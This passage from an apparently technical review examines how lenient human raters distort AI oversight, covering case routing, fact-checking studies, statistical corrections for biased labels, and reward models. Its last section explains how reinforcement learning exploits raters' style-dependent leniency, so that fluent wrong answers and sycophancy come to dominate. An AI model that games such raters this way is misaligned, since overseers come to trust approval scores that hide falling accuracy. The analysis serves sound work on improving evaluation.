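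With the lenient rater's two rates, this gives the same band of 34% to 91%.

Routing is difficult because it requires an estimate of the person's accuracy on each kind of case. The rater in the example is right 77% of the time overall. A router using only this figure would defer to her whenever the model was less than 77% sure of its judgment, which happens when it rates an answer between 23% and 77%. But on answers that the model rates at 25%, she is right only 61% of the time, while the model is right 75% of the time. On answers it rates at 85%, she is right 88% of the time and the model 85%, yet the router wouldn't defer to her.

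Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router can make the best choices only if it can separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is. The more finely the person's skill varies, the more information the router needs, and a router with enough information might make the person unnecessary. If her advantage comes from information the router lacks, even the best router will send her some of the wrong cases. Suppose the model is right on 70% of a group of answers. The rater is right 95% of the time on the half she knows about and 55% of the time on the rest. Her average is 75%, so the router sends her everything. If it could tell the halves apart, it would send her only the half she knows about, and the team would be right 82.5% of the time. Letting raters hand back answers they know little about could recover some of this lost accuracy.

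People's mistakes can be concentrated enough for a router to find them. Wilder and colleagues studied pathologists who looked for breast cancer in 127 images of lymph nodes under time pressure. More than 68% of their errors fell in 10% of the images, a group that could be identified from two visual features. That group has only about 13 images, and the researchers found it by searching the same data, so the real concentration is probably weaker.

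They also trained a model and its router together, to focus the model on cases that people find hard. The model's error rate in this group fell from 29% to zero. But it made more errors on images where the pathologists were almost perfect, and the total loss fell by only 2%. A developer with lenient raters could use the same approach to focus a model on the wrong answers those raters tend to approve.

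### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

The most detailed test of routing for AI oversight comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference standard.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, and this matched its accuracy fairly well. The human raters were 475 online workers without special training in fact-checking.

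| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with a human majority when its confidence is 0.62 or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with human raters who also saw evidence | 91.3% |

Routing sent 280 sentences to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Both were less accurate than on the whole set, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. An organisation that measures its raters on ordinary cases will overestimate how well they do on the cases a router sends them.

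The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which makes the gain look slightly too large. But several thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. The appendix gives the accuracy of the first human majority as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but even the higher figure is below the AI's accuracy.

Jain and colleagues report accuracy without separating true sentences from false ones, so their results don't show whether the human raters mostly accepted false sentences or rejected true ones. They also counted "unsupported", "disputed" and tied votes as "inaccurate", which would make lenient raters look stricter and makes the direction of the errors harder to guess. The study therefore shows that routing can work with imperfect raters, but not how well it works with lenient ones.

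The direction matters because the confidence threshold was the same for both of the AI's verdicts. If the AI's confidence is a calibrated probability, people judged the sentences to which it gave a 38% to 62% chance of being accurate. With lenient raters, the researchers should have used a higher threshold for the AI's "accurate" verdicts than for its "inaccurate" ones.

A second fact-checking experiment does show the direction. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people judge statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of which were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability that each statement was true, produced by GPT-4o without internet access. They called 69.6% of the statements true and were right 73.5% of the time. These figures imply that they accepted about 83% of true statements and 44% of false ones. Some of this leniency was reasonable,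 because the researchers had told them what share of the statements was true and paid them for accuracy.

### What raters should see

In a second round, the DeepMind researchers compared ten groups of raters on the sentences the AI was unsure about. One group worked without help, and nine saw different parts of the AI's output. Eight of these saw search results alone, search results with selected quotations, or some combination of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The ninth saw a debate, made up of an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

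The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing everything except the AI's confidence helped raters a lot when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Adding the confidence didn't prevent them from being misled, and raters who saw only the AI's overall verdict and its confidence also relied on the AI too much. Showing the verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance.

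Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, and the debate, at 64.9%, was no better than giving people no help. The debate was also twice as long as any other form of assistance, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides.

Only search results with quotations produced a statistically significant improvement over no help. With nine comparisons, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about one time in five. The final 91.3% also came from a new group that included earlier participants, so some of the gain may reflect practice.

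A third round supports that explanation. Unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing with these raters reached 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with quotations. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance that helps new raters can therefore become useless or harmful as they improve.

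Agarwal and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's view adds little once a router has chosen the right cases. They first measured people's accuracy at each AI probability shown to them. People did better than the AI only when that probability was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate copying the AI. The researchers then tested several arrangements with new participants.

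| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, for every statement | No | 68.9% |
| People, for every statement | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI, for every statement | – | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability helps if they have to make every decision, but makes almost no difference if the AI can decide the clear cases. People then judge only the cases where the AI is unsure, and its probability gives them little information about those. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 50%.

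These gains depend on the AI being weak enough for human help to matter. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, people would judge a much smaller share of the statements, and the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Recording the human verdict first

Showing raters the model's answer causes another problem if an analyst later combines their verdicts with the model's probability. A rater who has seen the answer may repeat it, and then her mistakes are no longer independent of the model's.

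Suppose the lenient rater copies the model's verdict half the time and judges for herself otherwise. The model gives each of 1,000 answers a 20% chance of being correct, so its verdict on all of them is "wrong". She rejects 500 of them by copying, including 100 correct ones. Among the other 500, she rejects 200 wrong answers and five correct ones. Of the 705 answers she rejects, 105 are correct, or 15%. An analyst who uses her original error rates would estimate 2.4%.

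Copying does the most damage to rejections here because a lenient rater's own rejections are so informative. Copying also hides her leniency. When she follows the model, she accepts about 30% of the answers it rates at 20% and 93% of those it rates at 80%. From these figures, the straight-line method described earlier would estimate her false-acceptance rate at 8% instead of 50%, and her true-acceptance rate at an impossible 114%.

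A rater who doesn't copy the model's judgment can still count the same evidence twice. The likelihood-ratio rule also does this when she and the model judge from the same text. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake because they treat AI advice as independent of what they already know.

In this model, the effect of advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, advice helps. If it is moderate, advice from a weak AI does harm and advice from a strong one helps. If it is large, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

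This is a theoretical result, and people don't always rely too much on AI. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave it too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Both errors are reasons to use a formula to combine human and model judgments when the necessary error rates are available.

The rater should first judge the case without seeing the model's verdict or probability. The organisation should record her verdict and combine it with the model's judgment. If the combined probability is still close to the cut-off, the organisation can show her the model's evidence and let her reconsider. Her second verdict should replace the first, not count as another vote, and it needs its own error rates.

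Hiding the AI's probability from people can keep their judgments at least roughly independent of it. When Agarwal and colleagues did this, the correlation between participants' assessments and the AI's was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones.

Some tasks are too hard for people without help, and fact-checkers may need sources that the model has found. Quotations influence raters less than verdicts do, but the model selects them, so raters' judgments still depend partly on the model. In the DeepMind study, showing quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and by 2.5 when it was wrong. An organisation that shows quotations should therefore show them when it measures its raters' error rates.

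### Asking a second person when the first disagrees

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that doesn't require knowing anyone's error rates. A person and a model judge a case separately. Their verdict stands if they agree; otherwise a second person decides. At least one person therefore supports every final decision.

The researchers applied the procedure to six existing data sets: two on skin cancer, two on world events, and one each on deepfake videos and criminal rearrests. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the model alone was more accurate than the tree on all six data sets, so the tree is mainly useful where a person has to approve every decision.

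Berger and colleagues' accuracy formula uses one accuracy for each judge, which hides leniency. Applying the same steps separately to correct and wrong answers reveals its effect. If both people accept a share a of some kind of answer and the model accepts a share m, the tree accepts

a² + 2a(1 − a)m

With the lenient rater's rates, a majority vote of two such raters and a model accepts 25% of wrong answers even if the model rejects them all, because the two raters can outvote it.

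The table applies the tree to 1,000 answers, using the model that gives half of them a 90% chance of being correct and the other half a 30% chance. It assumes that mistakes are independent. The balanced tiebreaker accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and distinguishes between them about as well as the lenient rater does.

| Method | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total mistakes |
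|---|---|---|---|
| One lenient rater | 30 | 200 | 230 |
| Majority of three lenient raters | 4 | 200 | 204 |
| Model alone | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Tree with a lenient tiebreaker | 16 | 125 | 141 |
| Tree with a balanced tiebreaker | 41 | 65 | 106 |

The tree does well here even with a lenient tiebreaker, and needs only about 1.4 human verdicts per answer. An organisation with a few stricter raters should still save them for breaking ties.

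A lenient tiebreaker does more harm when the model only slightly favours an answer. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers a 70% chance of being correct, and the first rater rejects 35 correct ones and 150 wrong ones. All 185 rejections conflict with the model's verdict of "correct", so they go to a second rater, who accepts 33 of the correct answers and 75 of the wrong ones. More than two-thirds of the 108 answers restored by the second rater are wrong.

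The organisation can prevent this by changing the model's threshold. As Berger and colleagues point out, the tree requires both people to accept an answer if the model always votes "no", but only one if it always votes "yes". With two lenient raters, one acceptance should be enough only if the model gives the answer more than an 84% chance of being right. Setting the threshold there keeps the 185 rejected answers in the example rejected. Below about 22%, an answer is more likely wrong than right even if both people accept it, so the organisation can reject it without asking anyone.

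The tiebreaker also has to make different mistakes from the first rater. If the two always agree, the tree returns the first rater's verdict regardless of the model's judgment. In five of Berger and colleagues' six data sets, people agreed with one another more than with the model, even after allowing for chance agreement. A second rater who is lenient for the same reasons as the first will often confirm the first rater's mistake when the model was right.

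## Estimating an overall rate from lenient labels and model judgments

An organisation often cares more about an overall rate, such as the share of a system's answers that are correct, than about any single answer. Mistakes on single answers don't affect this rate if they cancel out, but a lenient rater's mistakes don't cancel out. In the running example, she approves 200 wrong answers and rejects only 30 correct ones, so she estimates the share at 77% when it is 60%. Asking her to label more answers would only make the organisation more confident in the wrong figure.

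### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a share θ of the answers is correct, a rater who accepts a share H of the correct ones and F of the wrong ones will accept

A = Hθ + F(1 − θ)

of all answers. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (A − F) / (H − F)

For the lenient rater, this gives (0.77 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.60, the true share. This is the same formula used earlier to recover the true value from a lenient model's score, applied here to a total.

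In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to LLM judges. They show that the uncorrected figure is too high when θ is below F / (F + 1 − H) and too low when θ is above it. For the lenient rater that threshold is 91%, so her uncorrected figure would be too low for a system that got 95% of its answers right.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 verdicts, the standard error of her 77% is 1.3 points. Dividing by 0.45 raises it to 3.0 points, even if the analyst knows her two rates exactly. Her 1,000 verdicts then give about the same precision as 274 verified answers.

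In practice the analyst has to estimate the two rates from answers whose truth is known. With n verdicts, m₀ known wrong answers and m₁ known correct ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ²H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)²

With 1,000 verdicts and 50 known answers of each kind, the standard error is 8.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 44% to 76%. Unlimited further verdicts would narrow the interval only to between 45% and 75%, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 known answers.

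An organisation that verified 100 random answers and counted the correct ones would get an interval from 50% to 70%. For a rater this lenient, using the verified answers to estimate the overall rate directly is therefore more precise than using them to estimate her error rates and correct her labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, and even then the correction is better only if about half of the answers are correct.

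They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and they estimated its error rates from a tenth of the human votes. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the right value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish two models of similar quality. None of the seven judges they assessed on this task, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to improve on counting the human votes directly, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

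The Rogan–Gladen correction works even if the share of correct answers in the test set differs from the share in the real work, as it usually does when the test set is seeded. Suppose half of the seeded answers are correct. The lenient rater accepts 72.5% of them, so she seems 22.5 points too generous. Subtracting 22.5 points from the 77% she accepts in her ordinary work gives 54.5%, which is too low because the test set has a larger share of wrong answers for her to approve. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 60%. It assumes that she accepts correct answers at the same rate in both places, and likewise wrong answers, which may not hold if the system she checks is still being trained.

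### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the model's judgments instead of the rater's. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, set out the basic version for an average:

estimate = average model judgment on all answers + average gap between label and model judgment on the labelled answers

Suppose a model assigns 10,000 answers an average probability of 66% of being correct. Experts check a random 1,000 of them and find that 60.5% are correct, while the model's average for the same 1,000 is 66.5%. The model is 6 points too high on this sample, so we subtract 6 points from 66% and estimate that 60% of all the answers are correct. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, because we use the experts' labels to correct its average error. The estimate is more precise than one from the experts' labels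 alone if the difference between the label and the model's probability varies less from answer to answer than the label does.

This works well with true labels. The 1,000 expert labels alone would give a margin of error of 3.0 points. Adding judgments on all 10,000 answers from the model that gives half of them 90% and the other half 30% cuts the margin to 2.5 points.

Now suppose the lenient rater supplies the 1,000 labels. The calibrated model's average over the 10,000 answers is 60%, which is correct. On the labelled answers, the rater accepts 77% and the model's average is again 60%, so the method adds the 17-point gap and raises the estimate to 77%. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 80%. It reflects only the random variation from choosing which answers to label, so more labels would narrow it without moving it closer to the true rate of 60%.

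A 17-point gap between the labels and the model's judgments could mean that the labels are too generous or that the model is too harsh. Prediction-powered inference always treats the gap as model error. That is reasonable when experts wrote the labels, but when the model is calibrated and the raters are lenient, the error is in the labels.

The Rogan–Gladen correction fails in the same way if lenient labels serve as the truth. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of wrong ones, and 58% overall, which implies that 60% of answers are correct. Measured against the lenient rater's verdicts, the judge appears to accept only 69% of "correct" answers and 20% of "wrong" ones. The formula then gives (0.58 − 0.20) / (0.69 − 0.20), or 77% if the rates are not rounded first. This matches the rater's inflated acceptance rate and is much further from the true 60% than the judge's uncorrected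 58%.

### When the model's judgments help

A model's judgments can also make an estimate less precise. If they are only weakly related to the labels, the gap varies more than the labels do. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the model's contribution by a weight λ. With plenty of unlabelled cases, the best value of λ is

λ = Cov(label, model judgment) / Var(model judgment)

In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than the labels alone, however poor the model is. Mani and colleagues show that it can be less precise in small samples, because the analyst has to estimate λ, the weight on the model judgments, from the same scarce labels. This contradicts its inventors' claim that it would always improve on the labels. For PPI++ to be more precise than the labels alone on normally distributed data, the correlation between labels and model judgments must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where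 n is the number of labels. If the analyst splits the labels in half and uses each half to set λ for the other, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Labels | Correlation needed, one sample | Correlation needed, split sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

A good model can easily meet these thresholds, but the formula can underestimate how many labels are needed with real data. Mani and colleagues tested PPI++ on data from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, where the correlation was 0.81. According to the formula, the split-sample version should have helped from eight labels, but it began to help at about 20.

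The version without splitting had lower errors but misleading intervals. With 20 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Its intervals are always narrower than those from the labels alone, even when its estimate is worse.

Leniency also weakens the model's correlation with the labels. The model that gives 90% or 30% has a correlation of 0.61 with the truth but only 0.32 with the lenient rater's verdicts. By the split-sample formula, using the model would improve the estimate's precision with at least 10 true labels, or at least 24 lenient ones. With lenient labels, however, the tighter interval would be around 77%.

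A low weight λ can warn of a problem with the model or the labels. If the model is calibrated and the labels are true, λ is 1. With the lenient rater's labels it is 0.45, which is H − F, the slope of the straight line that earlier gave her error rates. However, an overconfident model with true labels can also produce a λ of 0.45, so a low value doesn't show whether the problem is in the model or the labels.

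Weighting also makes the earlier comparison between correcting a judge and counting verified answers less stark. That comparison used the verified answers only to estimate error rates, but a random sample of them can also be used to estimate the overall rate directly. In large samples, the variance of the combined estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of the verified answers alone, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and truth. For the lenient rater, ρ² is 0.27, so 100 verified answers and very many of her verdicts would give an estimate of 60% with a margin of error of 8.2 points, compared with 9.6 without her verdicts.

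### Having an expert review some of the labels

Recent work offers several ways to estimate a total when the human labels are themselves unreliable. The most dependable adds a small number of expert reviews. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend a method closely related to prediction-powered inference. The model scores every case. Ordinary raters label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. Each case then gets the value

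g + (R/π)(m − g) + (RV/πρ)(a − m)

Here g is a prediction of the expert's verdict from the model's score alone, m is a prediction that also uses the raters' labels, and a is the expert's actual verdict. R is 1 if raters labelled the case and 0 if not, and V is 1 if the expert reviewed it and 0 if not. The probability of being chosen for labelling is π, and the probability of being chosen for expert review is ρ, which no longer denotes a correlation. The average of these values estimates the overall rate.

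The raters' labels affect the estimate only through the prediction m. If a lenient rater's ticks are right 74% of the time, the fitted m predicts 74% for the items that rater ticks, and the last term corrects whatever error remains. The estimate is therefore unbiased however lenient the raters are, provided the expert is right and the analyst knows π and ρ.

The table shows what this would achieve in the running example with 10,000 model judgments, 1,000 lenient verdicts and 250 expert reviews. The figures are for the model that gives 90% or 30%, assuming that the rater's mistakes are independent of the model's.

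| Information used | Estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient verdicts | 77% | 2.6 points |
| Lenient verdicts and model | 77% | 2.7 points |
| Expert reviews | 60% | 6.1 points |
| Expert reviews and model | 60% | 4.8 points |
| All three | 60% | 4.5 points |

The two wrong estimates have the smallest margins of error. Once expert reviews are available, the lenient verdicts add little, so an organisation that hasn't yet paid for lenient verdicts might do better to buy more expert reviews.

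Chew and Williams found somewhat larger gains in simulations with 50,000 cases. They estimated how strongly a characteristic of the cases was related to the truth, using a regression slope whose true value was 1. The standard method treats the majority label of two raters as the truth. Its estimates were at least 0.4 too low, and its 95% intervals never contained the true slope in 1,000 repetitions. The intervals from Chew and Williams's method contained it about 95% of the time. Their method reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest setting and 10% in a more realistic one, compared with using only the expert reviews and the model. It made almost no difference in the hardest setting, where the raters were inaccurate and expert reviews were scarce.

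Another test used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that online workers had labelled for personal attacks. The new method reduced the error by 15%, and its intervals contained the target value 97.5% of the time. But the target value was estimated from other online workers' labels, so any leniency that all the workers shared would have counted as correct.

None of these experiments tests leniency directly. The simulated raters erred in both directions, and their mistakes nearly cancelled, so the overall rate estimated from the majority labels was off by less than one percentage point. The case for using the method with lenient raters rests on the proof, which allows for any pattern of rater errors.

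The proof requires every labelled case to have some chance of expert review. Many organisations break this rule by reviewing only the cases on which raters disagree. Suppose two raters, each with the lenient rater's error rates, label 1,000 answers independently. They both approve 100 of the wrong answers, and no expert reviews those. If the organisation accepts the raters' verdict wherever they agree, it will conclude that 70% of the answers are correct. Reviewing even one in twenty of the agreed cases, and counting each of those reviews twenty times, would remove the bias.

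### Using several imperfect judges

Sometimes no expert labels are available. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use at least three imperfect judges instead, who may be people or models. Their method first estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, as latent-class models do, but lets the rates vary with observed features of the case, such as its length or a numerical summary of its text. It then replaces each verdict x, which is 1 for a tick and 0 for a rejection, with

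M = (x − F) / (H − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a single verdict. A tick from the lenient rater becomes 1.11 and a rejection becomes −1.11. These numbers aren't probabilities, but their average over her verdicts is 0.60. For three judges, the method combines the corrected verdicts as

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

The average of this quantity also equals the true share, even if the analyst has one judge's error rates wrong, as long as the other two judges' rates are right.

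The method assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent once the truth and the observed features are known. This assumption is weaker than ordinary conditional independence. If every judge misjudges long answers, for example, the analyst can include length among the features.

Including fluency as a feature doesn't solve the worst form of shared leniency. If three raters accept every fluent answer, right or wrong, then H and F both equal 1 among fluent answers, and the formula divides by zero.

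Egami and Shin simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements to estimate how their tone differed between Facebook and television. With three judges, the 95% intervals from a majority vote contained the true difference in only 1.8% of 500 runs, while the intervals from Egami and Shin's method contained it in 94.8%. Even with 15 judges, the majority vote's intervals contained it in only 53.8% of runs. But the simulated judges made independent mistakes, as the method assumes, so the experiment shows only that the method works when this assumption holds.

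A second test used real labels. Three language models marked whether each of 1,412 online complaints in China accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing, and the researchers estimated how such accusations affected whether officials reported a complaint to their superiors. Expert labels for all the complaints gave an effect of −1.04. The new method gave −0.84 without any expert labels, while treating a single model's labels as the truth gave estimates from −0.39 to −1.87. Over 500 resamples, the new method's 95% intervals contained the expert figure 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for single models and 98% for a method that used 500 expert labels.

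The shortfall suggests that the models shared some mistakes. Two of the three came from OpenAI, although Egami and Shin recommend choosing judges from different model families. They also suggest including people who haven't seen the other verdicts, because people may make different mistakes from language models. A lenient rater can therefore be useful as one of three judges even if she is the least accurate. An analyst can partly test the independence assumption with four or more judges, but not with three.

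### Setting limits on the error rates

An organisation may know roughly how often an LLM judge errs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such knowledge to estimate how often a system fails. The method finds the failure rate and the judge's two error rates that together make the observed labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within set limits. These limits prevent a small, unlucky sample of human labels from producing implausible error rates.

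They tested it on toxic comments, where a small language model's classifications were either right or wrong, and on potentially unsafe responses from a chatbot. The limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Using separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the chatbot responses. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

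This doesn't correct leniency by itself. The limits apply to the LLM judge, and Shen and colleagues derive them by treating human labels as correct. If those labels came from the lenient rater, the limits would describe how well the judge agrees with her, and the estimate would again move towards 77%.

The same mathematics applies when the judge is a person, so an organisation could treat the lenient rater as the judge and a few expert labels as the truth. The rater's results on seeded answers could then supply the limits.

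Wrong limits cause an error that more data won't remove. Suppose the organisation wrongly assumes that no trained rater would approve more than 30% of wrong answers, and knows that she accepts 95% of correct ones. With many verdicts and few expert labels, the estimate would stay close to 72%, the lowest share of correct answers consistent with her 77% acceptance rate. Shen and colleagues show that slightly wrong limits can still improve estimates from small samples, where the gain in precision outweighs the bias, but that dropping the limits eventually works better as the data grow.

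### Auditing with fallible people

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compare having people check a sample of answers with using their labels to calibrate an LLM judge. For direct checking, they group the answers by the answering model's stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's results by the group's size. The confidence needn't be calibrated, because it only determines the groups.

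The test used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and 80.5% of the answers were correct. With 200 checks divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.5 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so the grouping helped only modestly. Checking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many checks went to small groups.

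Calibrating a judge rarely saved human labels. Eight models judged one another's answers, and calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only six of the 56 pairs. In the best of those six, direct checking would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. On MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, calibration would not have saved labels for any pair. Several judges accepted most correct answers but also many wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. Calibrating the lenient rater would take 2.3 times as many labels as direct checking.

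All of these experiments used exact answer keys in place of human labels. Choi and colleagues treat human error only in theory. They show that people's labels overstate the share of correct answers by

F(1 − θ) − (1 − H)θ

which is 0.20 − 0.03, or 17 points, for the lenient rater. They then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction within each confidence group. This assumes that a rater has the same two error rates in every group. If wrong answers that a model states confidently are also more persuasive, her false-acceptance rate will be higher in the confident groups, and correcting with her average rate will leave the figures for those groups too high. The figures for the other groups will then be too low, and the errors cancel in the total if the analyst measured her average rate on wrong answers typical of the whole set. If the test answers included too few confident mistakes, the total will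 be too high as well.

They also show how to calibrate a judge against fallible people. If the people's error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's, an analyst can calculate the judge's real error rates from how often the two agree. For the judge that seemed to accept 69% and 20% when measured against the lenient rater, this calculation recovers the true rates of 90% and 10%, and the estimated overall rate returns to 60%.

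If nobody knows how reliable the people are, one label per answer can't determine the total without further assumptions.

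## Training reward models on lenient labels

Companies also use human labels to train AI systems, and lenient labels can make those systems worse. People compare or mark a system's outputs. A reward model then learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning makes the system more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning human judgments into a reusable evaluator. The reward model can score far more outputs than people could read, so any leniency it has learned affects all of them.

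### Comparisons and accept/reject labels

Many reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater chooses the better of two answers. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where r is the quality of each answer and σ converts log odds into a probability. As with rankings, a rater who adds the same leniency b to both answers leaves the difference unchanged, and so her choices too.

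Leniency towards a particular kind of answer does have an effect. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term θ for how much a rater favours answers with some attribute, such as length. If only answer B has the attribute, the probability becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B − θ)

Suppose answer A is correct and one logit better than answer B, so that an unbiased rater would prefer it 73% of the time. If B is more fluent and a biased rater gives it a 1.5-logit bonus for fluency, she will prefer A only 38% of the time. A reward model trained on her choices will learn to score B above A.

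Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a bias that all the raters share. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes can show how raters' biases differ but not how large the shared part is, for the same reason that shared leniency can't be estimated in the Rasch model. For example, nobody can tell from the votes whether fluent answers are better or everyone overrates them.

Accept/reject labels preserve both kinds of leniency. In the same notation, a rater accepts an answer with the attribute with probability σ(r + b + θ), where neither b nor θ cancels. General leniency also makes these labels less informative. For example, if one answer is a logit above the neutral point and another is a logit below it, a neutral rater accepts them 73% and 27% of the time, a gap of 46 points. A rater who is three logits lenient accepts them 98% and 88% of the time, a gap of only 10 points. In a direct comparison,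 either rater would choose the better answer 88% of the time.

The harm from general leniency depends on how the developer uses the labels. If the developer trains the system to imitate every answer that the rater in the running example accepts, 26% of the training examples will be wrong. Many reinforcement-learning methods instead score several answers to the same question and reward each one relative to the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, shows that if a checker accepts a share H of correct answers and F of wrong ones, subtracting the average removes F and leaves a learning signal scaled by H − F. For the lenient rater, H − F is 0.45, so if she is equally lenient with all wrong answers, the system will learn more slowly but in the right direction.

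### How training finds what raters wrongly accept

Leniency is much more dangerous when it differs between wrong answers. Suppose 60% of a system's answers are correct, 30% are wrong and clumsy, and 10% are wrong but fluent. A rater accepts 95% of the correct answers, 34% of the clumsy ones and 98% of the fluent wrong ones. She accepts half of all wrong answers and 77% of all answers, the same overall rates as the rater in the running example.

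Now suppose a reward model learns her acceptance rates exactly, and training maximises the reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original system. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r / β)

where r is the answer's reward. A smaller β means stronger training.

| | Correct | Clumsy and wrong | Fluent and wrong | Rater accepts |
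|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 77% |
| Moderate training (β = 0.1) | 82% | 0.1% | 18% | 95% |
| Strong training (β = 0.01) | 23% | 0% | 77% | 97% |

Moderate training helps because it removes the clumsy mistakes. But nearly all the remaining wrong answers are fluent, so the rater's false-acceptance rate rises from 50% to 98% even though her standards haven't changed. With stronger training, the fluent wrong answers' three-point advantage in acceptance lets them dominate, and accuracy collapses, even though the rater's approval rises throughout training.

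Random mistakes would have done almost no harm. If the rater had accepted half of the wrong answers regardless of their style, moderate training would have made 99% of the answers correct. The actual rater made just as many mistakes on the original answers, but hers depended on style, so the system could learn to cause them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the weight e^(r / β) among the original system's answers. They apply this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. If a few sycophantic answers have extremely high rewards, strong training can increase sycophancy even though truthful answers score better on average. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward has a similar effect,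 without any training.

A slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the trained model. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a rule that prefers longer answers reproduces about 57% of the human choices in two public collections of comparisons, a preference of 0.28 in log odds. If that preference were entirely bias, the formula above with β = 0.1 would turn an even split between long and short answers into 94% long ones. Some longer answers are better, so the bias is probably smaller.

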